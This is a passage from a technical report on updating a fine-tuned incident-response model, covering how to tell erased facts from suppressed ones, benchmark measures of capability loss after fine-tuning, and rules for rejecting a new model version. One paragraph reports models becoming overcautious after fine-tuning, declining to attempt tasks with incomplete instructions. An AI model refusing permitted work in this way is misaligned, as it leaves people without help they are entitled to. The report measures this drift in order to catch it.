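Reading the 132 answers narrows down the cause. If 90 of them name a team or a fault that first appeared in March's tickets, whatever the question was about, the newest facts are intruding on the old ones, as they did in the twenty-fact chain. The team should then redo the update with varied examples of each new fact, mixed with questions about other old facts. If most of the other 42 give the owner of a similarly named service, that points to interference, for which an anchor to the earlier model's outputs is the better-tested remedy. The retrained model still gets 79% of the old facts right, so the archive itself is not the cause.

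The updated model also still gives the old answer for 64 of the 100 facts that March's tickets replaced. The retrained model gets 84% of all the changed facts right, which suggests that a model can learn them from the data and that March's update trained on them too little. The team could add more dated examples of each change and check that its replay data does not present the old answers as current. In the meantime, retrieval can supply the current answers.

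### Telling hidden facts from erased ones

How to restore the 132 answers depends on whether they are gone from the weights or are still there but the model can no longer retrieve them. Palit and colleagues point out that a score from one point in training cannot show which has happened. Three further checks can help.

The easiest check is to ask the question again in another form. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, a 27-billion-parameter model answered 78% of reworded questions about facts it had just learned when the prompt used the plain question-and-answer layout from training, but only 30% in the usual chat format. Testers can also ask the model to choose among teams that existed before March. In the simplified memory that Palit and colleagues studied, most hidden facts still ranked first among the older answers, even when recall was at its lowest.

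If rewording fails, the team can look at log-probabilities, as O'Neill and colleagues did. Since part of a raised probability may have nothing to do with the particular fact, a comparison with a false sentence in the same words is safer:

D = log p("Red owns checkout-cache-east") − log p("Green owns checkout-cache-east").

If *D* was near zero before the model learned the fact, rose when the model learned it, and is still well above zero, the model retains some of the fact. Using several false owners helps prevent a common team name from skewing *D*.

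Brief retraining is the strongest check of whether lost facts were removed from a model or only suppressed. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a study of deliberately removing knowledge from models, retrains a model for two passes on related paragraphs that leave out the answers to the test questions. Any answers that return must have been suppressed. An incident team could retrain a disposable copy of the model on half of the lost facts and test it on the other half, as Zheng and colleagues did with invented biographies. The team should also test it on some facts the model never learned, to see how much of the recovery is better guessing.

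A network may recover a rule slowly even when fine-tuning has not erased it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned them without some of its rules, and then retrained them on the original grammar. The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the longer the networks took to recover the rules, even while a simple probe could still read the old information from them almost perfectly. Recovery slowed because fine-tuning had kept making the rules less probable, and retraining had to undo that first.

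### Damage outside the incident questions

An update can also harm abilities that the incident questions don't test. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) looks for this harm with 28 existing benchmarks, which contain about 19,300 test items. The benchmarks cover what a model can do, how it behaves by default and how well it follows instructions. *CapTrack* reports each result as a percentage change from the starting model and classes a loss of 5–10% as moderate, 10–20% as major and more than 20% as catastrophic.

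Researchers fine-tuned seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data mixed with general examples. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data scored slightly higher on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following but 16.4% lower on tasks in other languages. Under matched conditions, supervised fine-tuning caused an average loss of 12.7%, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) caused a loss of less than 3%.

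Some models also became too cautious. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, Gemma models' willingness to attempt tasks with incomplete instructions fell by 54.9%, and Llama models' by 17.5%. The SEAT experiment showed the opposite problem, a loss of abstention, so a team has to watch for both.

*CapTrack* found only minor losses on its measures closest to hallucination, which cover claims unsupported by a supplied document and claims that repeat common misconceptions. Prashant and colleagues saw a much larger drop on the same misconceptions test after ordinary fine-tuning on new facts. *CapTrack*'s mix of general and specialist examples may explain its smaller losses, although the models and methods also differed. *CapTrack* works best as a supplement, since public benchmarks contain none of a company's own facts and the team did not test a long chain of updates.

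### When to reject an update

Finding no significant rise in wrong answers is weak evidence of safety, because a small test rarely finds anything. It is better to require evidence that any harm is small. For the invented incident model, the team could reject a new version if any of these holds:

- On old facts, a rise of more than 3 points in wrong answers remains plausible (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), compared with either the previous version or the frozen copy.
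- Abstention on questions without an answer has fallen by more than 5 points compared with either of them.
- Wrong answers about changed and new facts have not fallen since the previous version.

January passes because its rise of 1 point is plausibly no more than 2.1 points. February fails all three conditions. March fails the first two, but it fails the second only because it is compared with the frozen copy. February's version had already stopped abstaining, so comparing March with that version would not have revealed the failure.

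The team must set the limits in advance, based on how it weighs the consequences. If it runs dozens of *CapTrack* measures every month, some will look bad by chance. Even a single monthly test at the 5% level has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year with no real harm. Confirming alarms on a second set of questions, reserved for that purpose, reduces the risk.

Some software teams already use gates of this kind. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of tests whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes. *AgentDevel* (2026) compares each candidate version of an AI agent with the current one, counts the tasks that went from pass to fail and from fail to pass, and discards candidates that do not qualify. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports that, among more than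 20 internal releases, none of the versions its gate approved later had to be withdrawn, though the record covers only four weeks.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), the closest case to incident work, planted faults in systems that handle customer-service and IT tickets. When the researchers removed key safety rules from the prompt, the share of IT tickets handled within policy fell by 93 percentage points, and the gate blocked the change. The gate also blocked a subtler fault that lowered the share by 2 points, but that is about one of the 60 tickets tested, so the second rejection could easily have been due to chance.

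These gates mainly check changes to the prompts, documents and software around a model. With fine-tuning, developers must also avoid training the next version from a rejected one. In the example, March's update started from a version that already no longer tended to abstain. Under the rule, the team would have kept January's version in service, put urgent changes in the document store, and trained the next candidate from January's weights.
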